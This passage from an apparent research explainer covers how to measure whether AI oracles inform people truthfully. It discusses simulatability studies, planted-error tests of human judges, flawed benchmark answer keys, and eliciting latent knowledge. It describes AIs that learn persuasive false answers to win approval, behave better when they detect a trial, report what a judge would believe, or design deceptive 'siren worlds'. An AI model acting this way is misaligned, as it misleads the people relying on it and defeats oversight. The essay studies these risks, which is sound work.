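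A commenter raised this problem in general terms, and Armstrong agreed it was an issue. The commenter suggested a third AI to write the questions. It would earn a reward for questions that look 50-50 to the second AI, that the first AI can answer, and that the person gets wrong. This would aim the exam at gaps in the person's understanding, but the commenter doubted the details were right, since the questions should be hard without being impossible. The third AI could also fill the exam with facts that are hard to learn and don't matter.

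Armstrong gave his own answer that June in *Understanding the important facts* (2017). His example is an AI that teaches people about air pressure in Antarctica when they care whether free humans still exist. An "accuracy-increasing statement" is one that would improve a person's understanding if they heard it. Someone understands the important facts about a world if no short statement of this kind would radically change how good they think that world is. The councillor fails this test because "the wall would flood the hospital" is short and accurate, and hearing it would change her mind completely.

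Armstrong saw that a true fact can also mislead if someone presents it in the worst possible light. In his example, an AI forgot to mention that everyone is under the influence of brain slugs, but brain slugs are a popular kind of hat that stores backup memories. So he considers a weaker condition, which allows a short statement to change the person's view radically as long as further accurate statements would change it back.

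This seems like the right thing to ask for, but it is hard to check because somebody has to search for the short statements, and the best searcher is likely to be another AI. The weaker condition also has a loophole that Armstrong doesn't mention. If the councillor were told about the hospital, a persuasive AI might be able to talk her back into voting for the wall using only true statements. She would then count as having understood the important facts even if nobody ever told her about the hospital.

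### How many tests it takes

Armstrong gives no figures for how precisely such an exam measures understanding, but they are easy to work out. If someone understands a share $u$ of the questions and guesses the rest, their expected score is

$$s = u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

A person who understands 80% of the questions therefore scores 90%, and one who understands 70% scores 85%. Someone who understands nothing scores 50%, so a score of 60% means the person understood only 20% of the questions.

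The formula assumes that people guess when they don't understand, but they may have been misled, in which case they will be wrong more than half the time. An 80% score could come from someone who understands 60% of the questions and guesses the rest, or from someone who understands 80% and has confident false beliefs about the other 20%. The second person is probably more dangerous on a council. Asking for probabilities, and rewarding them with a proper scoring rule, could distinguish the two people where yes/no replies can't.

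Now suppose that developers have two versions of the first AI. People score 90% after talking to one and 85% after talking to the other. The number of tested answers that each version needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times 0.10 + 0.85\times 0.15)}{(0.90-0.85)^2} \approx 682$$

At one test per thousand conversations, each version needs about 700,000 conversations to reach 700 tests. A town's advice service that held 1,000 conversations a day would need almost two years per version.

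Surprise tests in ordinary use are a poor way to compare versions, even if they work well as an incentive. Testing everyone in a trial before release would be much more efficient. If a test takes ten minutes, 700 tests take about 120 hours. Developers could also ask each person twenty questions, though replies from the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between those replies is 0.2, a developer would need about 170 people per version, compared with 35 if every reply were independent. However, an AI might be able to tell a trial from ordinary use and explain things better in the trial.

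### Predicting what an AI will answer

Researchers already test understanding with new questions, though usually understanding of an AI rather than of the world. They call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines it for a model that gives an answer $o_x$ and an explanation $e_x$ to a question $x$. A person who reads all three forms some idea of how the model behaves, written as a function $h$. For any new question $x'$, $h(x')$ is either the answer the person expects from the model or $\bot$ if they can't tell. By the paper's standard, a good explanation is general, so that it helps with questions other than the original, and precise, so that the person's predictions match what the model does.

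Suppose someone asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it says yes because all aquatic animals swim. The person will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If the model then says that starfish don't swim, the explanation has failed, even though the second answer is correct. The standard here is the model's own behaviour, just as the standard in one version of the truth channel is the first AI's own estimate.

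Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. They took 50 yes/no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and wrote seven follow-ups to each, using seven different methods. Their 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth told them to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own.

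The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 100 questions for each of the seven types of follow-up, the gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The human results are weaker than the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as for AI judges. Accuracy rose for five types of follow-up, stayed the same for one and fell for one.

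The volunteers felt that they understood GPT-4 much better, but an exam showed that they had learned very little. A developer who went by their confidence would have called the explanations a success, which is worrying for any system that relies on people's approval.

The volunteers' notes help explain the results. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students have a guaranteed lunch. But in another case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive explanation that doesn't determine the model's next answer can turn a correct prediction into a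 wrong one.

Explanations had little room to help on some follow-ups, because people could already predict the answer. When a follow-up swapped words such as "all" and "some", people were right 82% of the time without the explanation. When it changed an assumption in the question ("If there were no king of France but a president instead..."), they were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than tossing a coin. A developer could make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing which follow-ups to ask. Armstrong's question set has the same problem.

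Hong and Roth also had AIs take these exams in place of people, using explanations from three models. A weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and a stronger one about 15, far more than the two points that people gained. On the questions that people had also answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, which isn't much better than chance on yes-or-no questions. So the AI judges' gains are weak evidence of what people would learn.

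Researchers still disagree about whether an AI can stand in for people in these tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the answers of a first model with the same architecture, and uses the result to estimate how useful each kind of explanation is to people. The justification is that earlier work found that such scores correlate positively with people's ratings. But ratings may not be a good standard, given how confident Hong and Roth's volunteers were. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that AI simulators can bypass explanations. For instance, an AI that would have given the same answer anyway can predict it without reading the explanation. The same paper notes that controlled studies with people are hard to scale, which is presumably why AI substitutes are popular.

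The before-and-after design at least shows how well the predictor could do without help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare a model's own account of its reasoning with a verbal summary of which parts of the input mattered most. A truth channel should have a similar baseline. If the councillor could already answer 85% of the questions before she spoke to the first AI, a score of 90% afterwards is less impressive.

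Most oracle answers are longer than a yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to tasks such as summarising news and answering open-ended medical questions. Nobody could predict a whole summary word for word, so the test is whether the explanation narrows the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention the opening ceremony. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that explanations in this study helped more on tasks that call for skill than on those that call for knowledge. That is discouraging for oracles, since people mostly consult them for knowledge.

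### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A chess study had a more hopeful result, with much harder material. AlphaZero, an AI from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

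They first searched for concepts, which they represent as directions in the network's internal numbers. For each concept, they found the simplest direction that fitted a set of examples from AlphaZero's play. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves. To check that a concept was new, they tried to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it better. This check removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

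The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase they had to find the best move without help. In the second they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. In the third they had to solve new puzzles that used the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

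| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 52 (46%). A chess position has many possible moves, so 46% is much better here than it would be on yes/no questions.

One concept is to provoke a weakness before exploiting it. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and then moved it back to the natural square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which in one line let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the advantage. Without the pawn move, White would lose in the same line. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in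 the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 13 to 24 only a few per cent of the time. But Schut and colleagues accept that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so the third set may have been easier. They describe no comparison group of players who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations in between. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

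The marking can give players too little credit or too much. A move counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. In their notes on the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned this move but then played something else, so the scores may understate what they learned. One grandmaster chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero in the first phase but missed the queen move that made the plan so strong. The player got full credit, then failed a new puzzle on the same concept in the third phase. One right answer was poor evidence that this player had understood the idea, and Armstrong's exam has only one answer per person.

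AlphaZero also wasn't trained to teach or rewarded for how well people learned from it. Its calculations were the same ones it would have used to win a game. In the truth channel, the first AI's reward depends on the person's score, which could make it much better at either teaching or cheating. Chess would be a good place to test which. Developers could train an AI to explain positions to club players and reward it when the players solve new ones. A strong engine that had no part in the training would mark the moves. A second group could study the same positions with only the engine's calculations. If the first group did better than the second on new puzzles but no better in real games, the AI would probably have learned to teach to the test.

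## Measuring how often the judges are right

A chess engine can check a chess move, but most questions need a human judge, and human judges make mistakes. Their verdicts on an oracle's answers can't be used to measure how often they are wrong, because a 90% approval rate could come from an excellent oracle or from judges who accept nearly everything.

### Planting answers

A developer can measure how often judges are right by giving them answers she already knows to be right or wrong. To test the judges of a medical oracle, she could collect 100 answers that specialists have checked against primary sources and make 100 wrong ones, for example by changing a dose or reversing the result of a trial. She would then mix all 200 into the judges' ordinary work without telling them which are right.

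The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that judges reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they reject. Measuring accuracy requires both rates, because a judge could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting every answer or a false-alarm rate of zero by accepting every answer.

The planted errors should resemble the oracle's own. Judges will notice a dose that is 1,000 times too high more easily than a fluent answer that cites a real trial for something the trial never measured. The oracle's past mistakes are probably the best source, although any collection of them leaves out those nobody found. Planting too many errors may also make judges more suspicious than usual, for example if they normally see one wrong answer in twenty and suddenly see one in two.

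### What twelve experts caught

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind on people checking an AI's assessments. The AI, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. The 12 judges came from universities in Taiwan, and all had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience.

The judges watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and first scored them without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. Dong and colleagues warned the judges that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that 34 of its scores had been changed by at least two points. The researchers later discarded 8 of the changed scores as unsuitable, which left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that were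 within a point of the correct one.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, the largest errors. They caught 51% of the errors that made a score too generous and 40% of those that made it too harsh.

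These rates depend on which ratings the researchers counted as rejections. If a neutral 3 had also counted, the experts would have caught more errors and raised more false alarms. Catch rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies define rejection the same way.

These rates may not apply to oracles. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video alone. Checking an oracle's answer often takes outside knowledge, which would probably lower the catch rate. But a score for pacing is partly a matter of opinion, and people may find plain factual errors easier to reject. A single researcher also decided which scores were correct after reading both the AI's comments and the experts' ratings, which may have made some of the AI's scores look more accurate than they were.

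Even when the experts noticed an error, they often did nothing about it. They could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, but did so in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct score. A developer who recorded only the final scores would have missed much of what the experts noticed.

### From approval to accuracy

A developer who knows both rates can work out how approval depends on accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If judges approve everything they don't reject, they approve a share $1-f$ of the right answers and a share $1-c$ of the wrong ones:

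$$\text{approval} = a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-c)$$

With the EduPanel study's rates, $c=0.44$ and $f=0.10$, an AI that is right 80% of the time gets $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.56 = 0.832$, or 83% approval. An AI that is right half the time gets $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.56 = 0.73$, or 73%. The 30-point drop in accuracy lowers approval by only 10 points. An AI that was always wrong would still get 56%, and a perfect one would get 90%.

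The judges help someone who reads only the approved answers, but not much. About 87% of the first AI's approved answers are right, compared with 80% of all its answers. For the second AI, the share rises from 50% to 62%.

To get from approval back to accuracy, collect the terms that contain $a$:

$$\text{approval} = (1-c) + a(c-f)$$

Then subtract $1-c$ from both sides and divide by $c-f$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{approval} - (1-c)}{c-f}$$

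With 73% approval, this gives $(0.73-0.56)/0.34 = 0.5$, which is the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The division by $c-f$ also magnifies errors. At the EduPanel rates, an error of one point in the approval rate becomes an error of about three points in the accuracy estimate. As $c$ and $f$ approach each other, the estimate becomes useless. The table shows this for an oracle that is right 80% of the time and whose judges have marked 400 answers. The last column gives the 95% margin of error from sample size alone.

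| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Approval if 80% are right | Approval if 50% are right | Margin on estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 78% | 53% | ±5 points |
| 44% | 10% | 83% | 73% | ±11 points |
| 15% | 10% | 89% | 88% | ±61 points |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | no estimate |

In the bottom row, judges reject right and wrong answers equally often, so their verdicts contain no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero. The oracle still has a 90% approval rate, which might look impressive to someone who hadn't measured the judges.

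The developer also has to estimate $c$ and $f$. If 100 judges each see one planted error and 44 of them catch it, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 34% to 54%. At 83% approval, that uncertainty alone means the oracle's accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 85%.

The estimate is probably worse if the planted errors are easier to spot than the oracle's own. Suppose the oracle is right half the time, and judges catch 44% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones. Approval will be 80%, and the formula will estimate the oracle's accuracy at 71%. Training can widen this gap, because an AI rewarded for approval may learn to make the errors that judges miss. Sometimes the estimate is impossible. If approval reaches 95%, the formula gives an accuracy of 115%, so at least one of the rates must be wrong for these answers.

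### Agreement is not accuracy

It is easier to have two judges mark the same answers and report how often they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random but kept the same overall rejection rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

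Suppose Ana and Ben mark 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Both learned the subject from the same textbook, and 15 of the wrong answers repeat a mistake in it. Both accept these 15 along with the 70 right ones, and reject the other 15. Their kappa is 1, which means perfect agreement, but each caught only half of the wrong answers.

Cleo and Dev learned from different books, so their mistakes are independent. Each catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. On average they agree on 77.8% of the answers, compared with 57.2% expected by chance, so their kappa is about 0.48. A developer who chose judges by kappa would hire Ana and Ben, even though Cleo and Dev are each right slightly more often (87% of the time, compared with 85%).

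The difference grows as the developer adds judges. A majority vote of three judges like Cleo catches about 90% of the wrong answers and rejects about 3% of the right ones. Three judges who all learned from Ana's textbook still catch 50%.

The EduPanel study includes an example of a shared error. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, says that the cell copies its DNA during a stage called prophase I, but the copying is already finished by then. The AI flagged the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

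Judges can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate. After the experts saw the AI's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two judges. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently. But 12 people who read the same comments will tend to agree more whether or not the comments are right. The experts' average error also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, which is better evidence that the AI helped. Some of this improvement could have come from practice, since no comparison group scored the videos twice without the AI.

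When two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, they chose the wrong one at least 13% of the time on average. No similar calculation gives an upper limit on their error rate.

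### Length, formality and references

People who can't easily check an answer tend to judge it by how it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how three academics evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat over three rounds. The first round asked about events such as the Olympics, the second about everyday problems such as a delayed bus, and the third about things that didn't exist. Two other researchers completed the same evaluation forms before analysing the three academics' comments.

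The evaluators rewarded long answers, formal structure and many references. One complained that an answer was "too brief", although the researchers considered it clear and complete. Evaluators rarely objected to irrelevant material and sometimes treated it as a bonus. They often gave good marks for credibility when the references were weak or the links didn't work, and sometimes criticised answers with sound references and correct facts.

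Answers can vary widely in length without a matching difference in quality. Asked about passengers' rights when a bus is late, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386. In another case, Gemini described the results of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, and cited credible references on topics such a summit might have discussed. A judge who checked only that the references existed would have found nothing wrong.

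Scoring each quality separately didn't solve the problem. The evaluators confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, so they often recorded one general impression under several criteria. They also disagreed widely with one another. One evaluator gave an answer about a train journey the lowest mark for relevance, another gave it an average mark and the third gave it the highest.

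The study had only three evaluators, all from the same research team, so it can show that these habits occur but not how common they are. The researchers also didn't vary length while keeping the content fixed, so some of the long answers may have deserved their marks. Oliveira and colleagues do cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, also from 2025, which found that longer answers increase users' confidence even when the answers are less accurate.

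A developer could measure the effect of presentation directly by planting two versions of each wrong answer, a plain one of 100 words and a formal one of 400 words with ten references, both making the same false claim. If judges caught 60% of the short versions and 35% of the long ones, the presentation would have lowered the catch rate by 25 percentage points. The developer would also need separate catch rates for short and long answers, because an oracle that started writing longer answers would gain approval without becoming more accurate.

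### Judges who don't notice a switched verdict

Developers sometimes ask judges to explain their verdicts, hoping to expose careless judgments. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that explanations are weak evidence of care. It used choice blindness, the tendency not to notice when someone swaps your choice for the option you rejected. Psychologists first demonstrated this with pictures of faces.

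Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each picked the better answer from 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with one answer, presented as the one they had selected, and had to explain why they had selected it. On four of these pages, the answer shown was actually the one they had rejected. The other answer was no longer visible, so they had to rely on memory.

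The participants objected to only 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One person had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" because of an association with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

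That doesn't mean people were fooled 91% of the time, because in 69 of the 200 cases their explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it at some level. Only 42 explanations clearly drew on the switched answer, and 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). AI raters did most of this sorting, and Wu had the results checked by hand. Some participants who never objected to the switching during the task described it later in a questionnaire.

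Their preferences may also have been weak. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By contrast, a doctor who has just rejected a dangerous dose would presumably notice if the screen said she had approved it. The experiment also didn't measure whether the original choices were right, so it gives no catch rate.

It does show that developers shouldn't count on judges to notice mistakes in the records. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings for training, that nobody found until months after release. Correcting it changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of the examples. A better check is to show judges the same pair of answers again a week later, without their earlier verdict. If they often choose differently, either the record is wrong or their preference was never firm.

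AI judges have a different weakness, in that they can be led to abandon their own choices. Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. However, some of them seem to have been relying on the reasons they had just written, which were still in the conversation. When the judges had given a choice without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open pressure worked much better than the false claim, and the typical AI judge gave way 91% of the time when told that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider.

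### When the answer key is wrong

The measured catch and false-alarm rates also depend on the developer labelling her planted answers correctly. Suppose she has mislabelled 10 of her 100 right answers and 10 of her 100 wrong ones. A perfect judge would appear to have a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, because her mistakes would be counted as the judge's.

Experts wrote the answer keys for several of the best-known AI tests, and audits have found many errors in them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions by specialists in many fields. Later that year FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. The audit, described in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), used independent experts and an AI that searches scientific papers. It found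 that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of all terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse pointed out that researchers have only ever made five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter.

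The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes FutureHouse's explanation for the wrong answers: reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes, and writers had to submit questions that leading AIs got wrong. The second rule raises the share of wrong answer keys, because an AI can "fail" a question either because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the organisers keep only those where an AI's answer differs from the key. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it fails 95 of the 950 good questions and practically all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. If the AI is right only half the time, the share rises to about 10%. The filter therefore raises the share of wrong keys more as AIs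 improve.

The test's creators then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. So much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how many experts had to object before a question was flagged.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, several AIs attempted it eight times to see whether they could reproduce the official answer, and another group of experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the explanation that came with an answer, so 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers. One question was about a method in which one AI model drafts text and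 another accepts or rejects each piece. According to the official answer, a model checking its own drafts would reject some of them because of rounding in the hardware, although in theory it should accept them all.

These corrections raised most models' scores by about 8 to 10 points. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43%. On the questions where the researchers had changed the problem or the answer, its score rose from 14% to 52%. The order of the models on the full test barely changed, so the faulty key had mainly made all of them look weaker. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested. One of these, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained about 8 points on the full test, a fairly typical gain.

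FrontierMath had similar flaws, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch repaired 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar.

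A program can mark answers as badly as a person if people write bad tests for it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs for AIs to fix and uses hidden tests to check each fix. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

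An AI that fixed every bug correctly in its own way could therefore fail up to 16% of the problems. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, probably because they had seen them in training. A model that copies the original fix will pass even an unfairly narrow test, so the highest scores may partly reflect memory. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too and found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

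OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that an AI had struggled with. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good answers, but it can't find tests that accept bad ones, because the AI passes those. Correcting only the wrong rejections raises scores. To find the wrong acceptances, auditors would also have to check a random sample of the answers that passed.

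## What an AI learns when verdicts are its reward

A random sample of an AI's answers shows how often judges are wrong about the answers it gives now. Training the AI with their verdicts as its reward changes which answers it gives, so the judges can end up wrong far more often than the sample showed.

Suppose an oracle can answer a question in three ways. Judges approve the true answer 90% of the time, a clumsy false answer 10% of the time and a persuasive false answer 95% of the time. Before training, the oracle gives the true answer 95% of the time, the clumsy one 4% and the persuasive one 1%. A developer who audits a random sample will find that judges catch 73% of the wrong answers, and that about 98% of the answers they approve are right. She could reasonably decide that their verdicts are good enough to train on. But a system that maximises approval gives the persuasive false answer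 every time, because judges approve it most often. Approval rises from 87% to 95%, accuracy falls from 95% to zero, and the judges now catch only 5% of the wrong answers.

A penalty on drift like InstructGPT's usually stops training short of this maximum. If the reward $r$ is the approval rate and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty, the AI does best by giving each answer with a probability proportional to

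$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before training. The persuasive false answer therefore gains on the true one by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.05$ its share grows from 1% to about 3%, at $\beta=0.01$ to 61%, and at $\beta=0.005$ to over 99%. A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also hold back the improvements that the training was for. The developer has to set it without knowing that the persuasive answer exists.

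Choosing the best of several drafts has the same effect without any further training. If a reward model has learned the judges' approval rates exactly and picks the highest-scoring draft, it will pick the persuasive false answer whenever the drafts include one. This happens about 10% of the time with ten drafts and 63% of the time with a hundred.

The oracle learns to give whichever answer judges approve more often. If judges approved the persuasive false answer 85% of the time, they would still fail to catch it far too often, but the same training would make the oracle tell the truth. A modest improvement in the judges can therefore change which answer the oracle learns to give, but lowering the rate from 99% to only 92% would not, because judges would still approve the false answer more often than the true one.

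### Reporting what it knows or predicting the judge

Better judges help with questions they can get right. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem that remains even when every verdict in training is correct. They called it eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is knowledge that an AI's internal model of the world contains but that its answers may not reveal.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the whole theft internally, but people watching the video would see a diamond in its usual place. The developers want to train a part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training could produce either of two reporters:

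- One looks up the answer in the AI's model of what happened and puts it into words.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

People train the reporter on cases they can check. Both reporters say "yes" if nobody has touched the diamond and "no" if a thief carries it out in full view. They earn the same reward wherever the judge is right, so no amount of this data can separate them. They differ only when a thief has fooled the camera, and in those cases the judge can't give a correct verdict.

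Mistakes in the training data give the second reporter an advantage. If the judge is wrong about 20 cases out of 1,000, the first reporter earns 980 points and the second earns 1,000. Correcting all 20 only produces a tie. The developer could stage some thefts herself, so that she knows more than the video shows, but the second reporter might then learn to predict what somebody with her extra information would believe. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a training method that would produce the first reporter even in the worst case, but didn't find one.

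An oracle trained on verdicts could learn to give either its own best guess or the judge's. Asked about the village bridge, it would answer 1871 in the first case and 1884 in the second.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong explored a much more extreme search for approval. He imagines an evil AI confined like an oracle, able only to propose future worlds and a plan for reaching each one. People inspect these worlds and decide which to bring about. The AI would design a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides something hideous. It has many ways to do this because a future universe is vastly more complicated than any set of checks people could run on it.

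Even without an AI, a wide enough search for the possible world that best passes inspection could find a siren world. It could also find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but is as appealing to inspectors as possible, and may be terrible in other ways. He doubts that a truly good world would do best on inspection, because its inhabitants wouldn't spend their time telling a hypothetical observer how happy they are. Adding checks doesn't remove the problem, because the search would then favour worlds that pass those too.

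Armstrong's remedy is to search less. Suppose 1 world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and 1 in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. He suggests examining about $10^{101}$ random worlds and choosing the most appealing. That search would find about ten acceptable worlds on average and have about a 1 in $10^{19}$ chance of including a deceptive one. A search through $10^{121}$ worlds would find about ten deceptive ones and almost certainly pick one of them, because they look best. A commenter suggested stopping at the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed this was better.

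The figures are an illustration, and nobody knows the real proportions. They also assume that the candidates are random. In Armstrong's more practical version, the candidates are the futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, about 33 million in all. That is probably too few to include a deceptive one by chance, but only if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval. An oracle that trains on verdicts is a smaller-scale example of such an AI.

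Commenters objected that the best-looking world is still the best bet. If approval is the best available guide to how good a world is, worlds with higher scores should be better on average. The top scorer probably won't be the best world, but the argument doesn't show that it will be worse than a random acceptable one. Even if approval scores couldn't distinguish better acceptable worlds from worse ones, choosing the top scorer would do no harm on average. One critic was horrified by the remedy, which amounts to pursuing the wrong goal less effectively.

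Armstrong replied that looking good takes effort away from being good. If someone wants apples and the search maximises bananas, the world with the most bananas probably contains no apples. Another commenter argued that a world becomes harder to improve as it gets closer to perfect, while exploiting a human bias stays about equally hard, so a search that keeps raising the score will eventually exploit the bias.

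The objection would be right about an estimate that already allowed for deception, because such an estimate would mark down anything suspiciously attractive. Judges' verdicts usually aren't like that. In the three-answer example, approval is a very good guide to the oracle's ordinary answers, yet its highest score goes to a false one. Whether the top scorer is a good bet depends on what the top scorers are like, and a sample of ordinary answers says little about that. Armstrong's reply is weaker for single answers than for worlds, though, since an oracle can often make a true answer persuasive at little cost. (An oracle that is free to invent its evidence still has more options.)

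### Three senses of hacking a human

People who worry about AIs "hacking" humans may mean quite different things, and Armstrong separates three of them:

1. The AI convinces, tricks or forces someone to take a specific action.
2. The AI changes someone's values so that they prefer certain outcomes.
3. The AI completely overwhelms someone's independence and turns them into a weak extension of itself.

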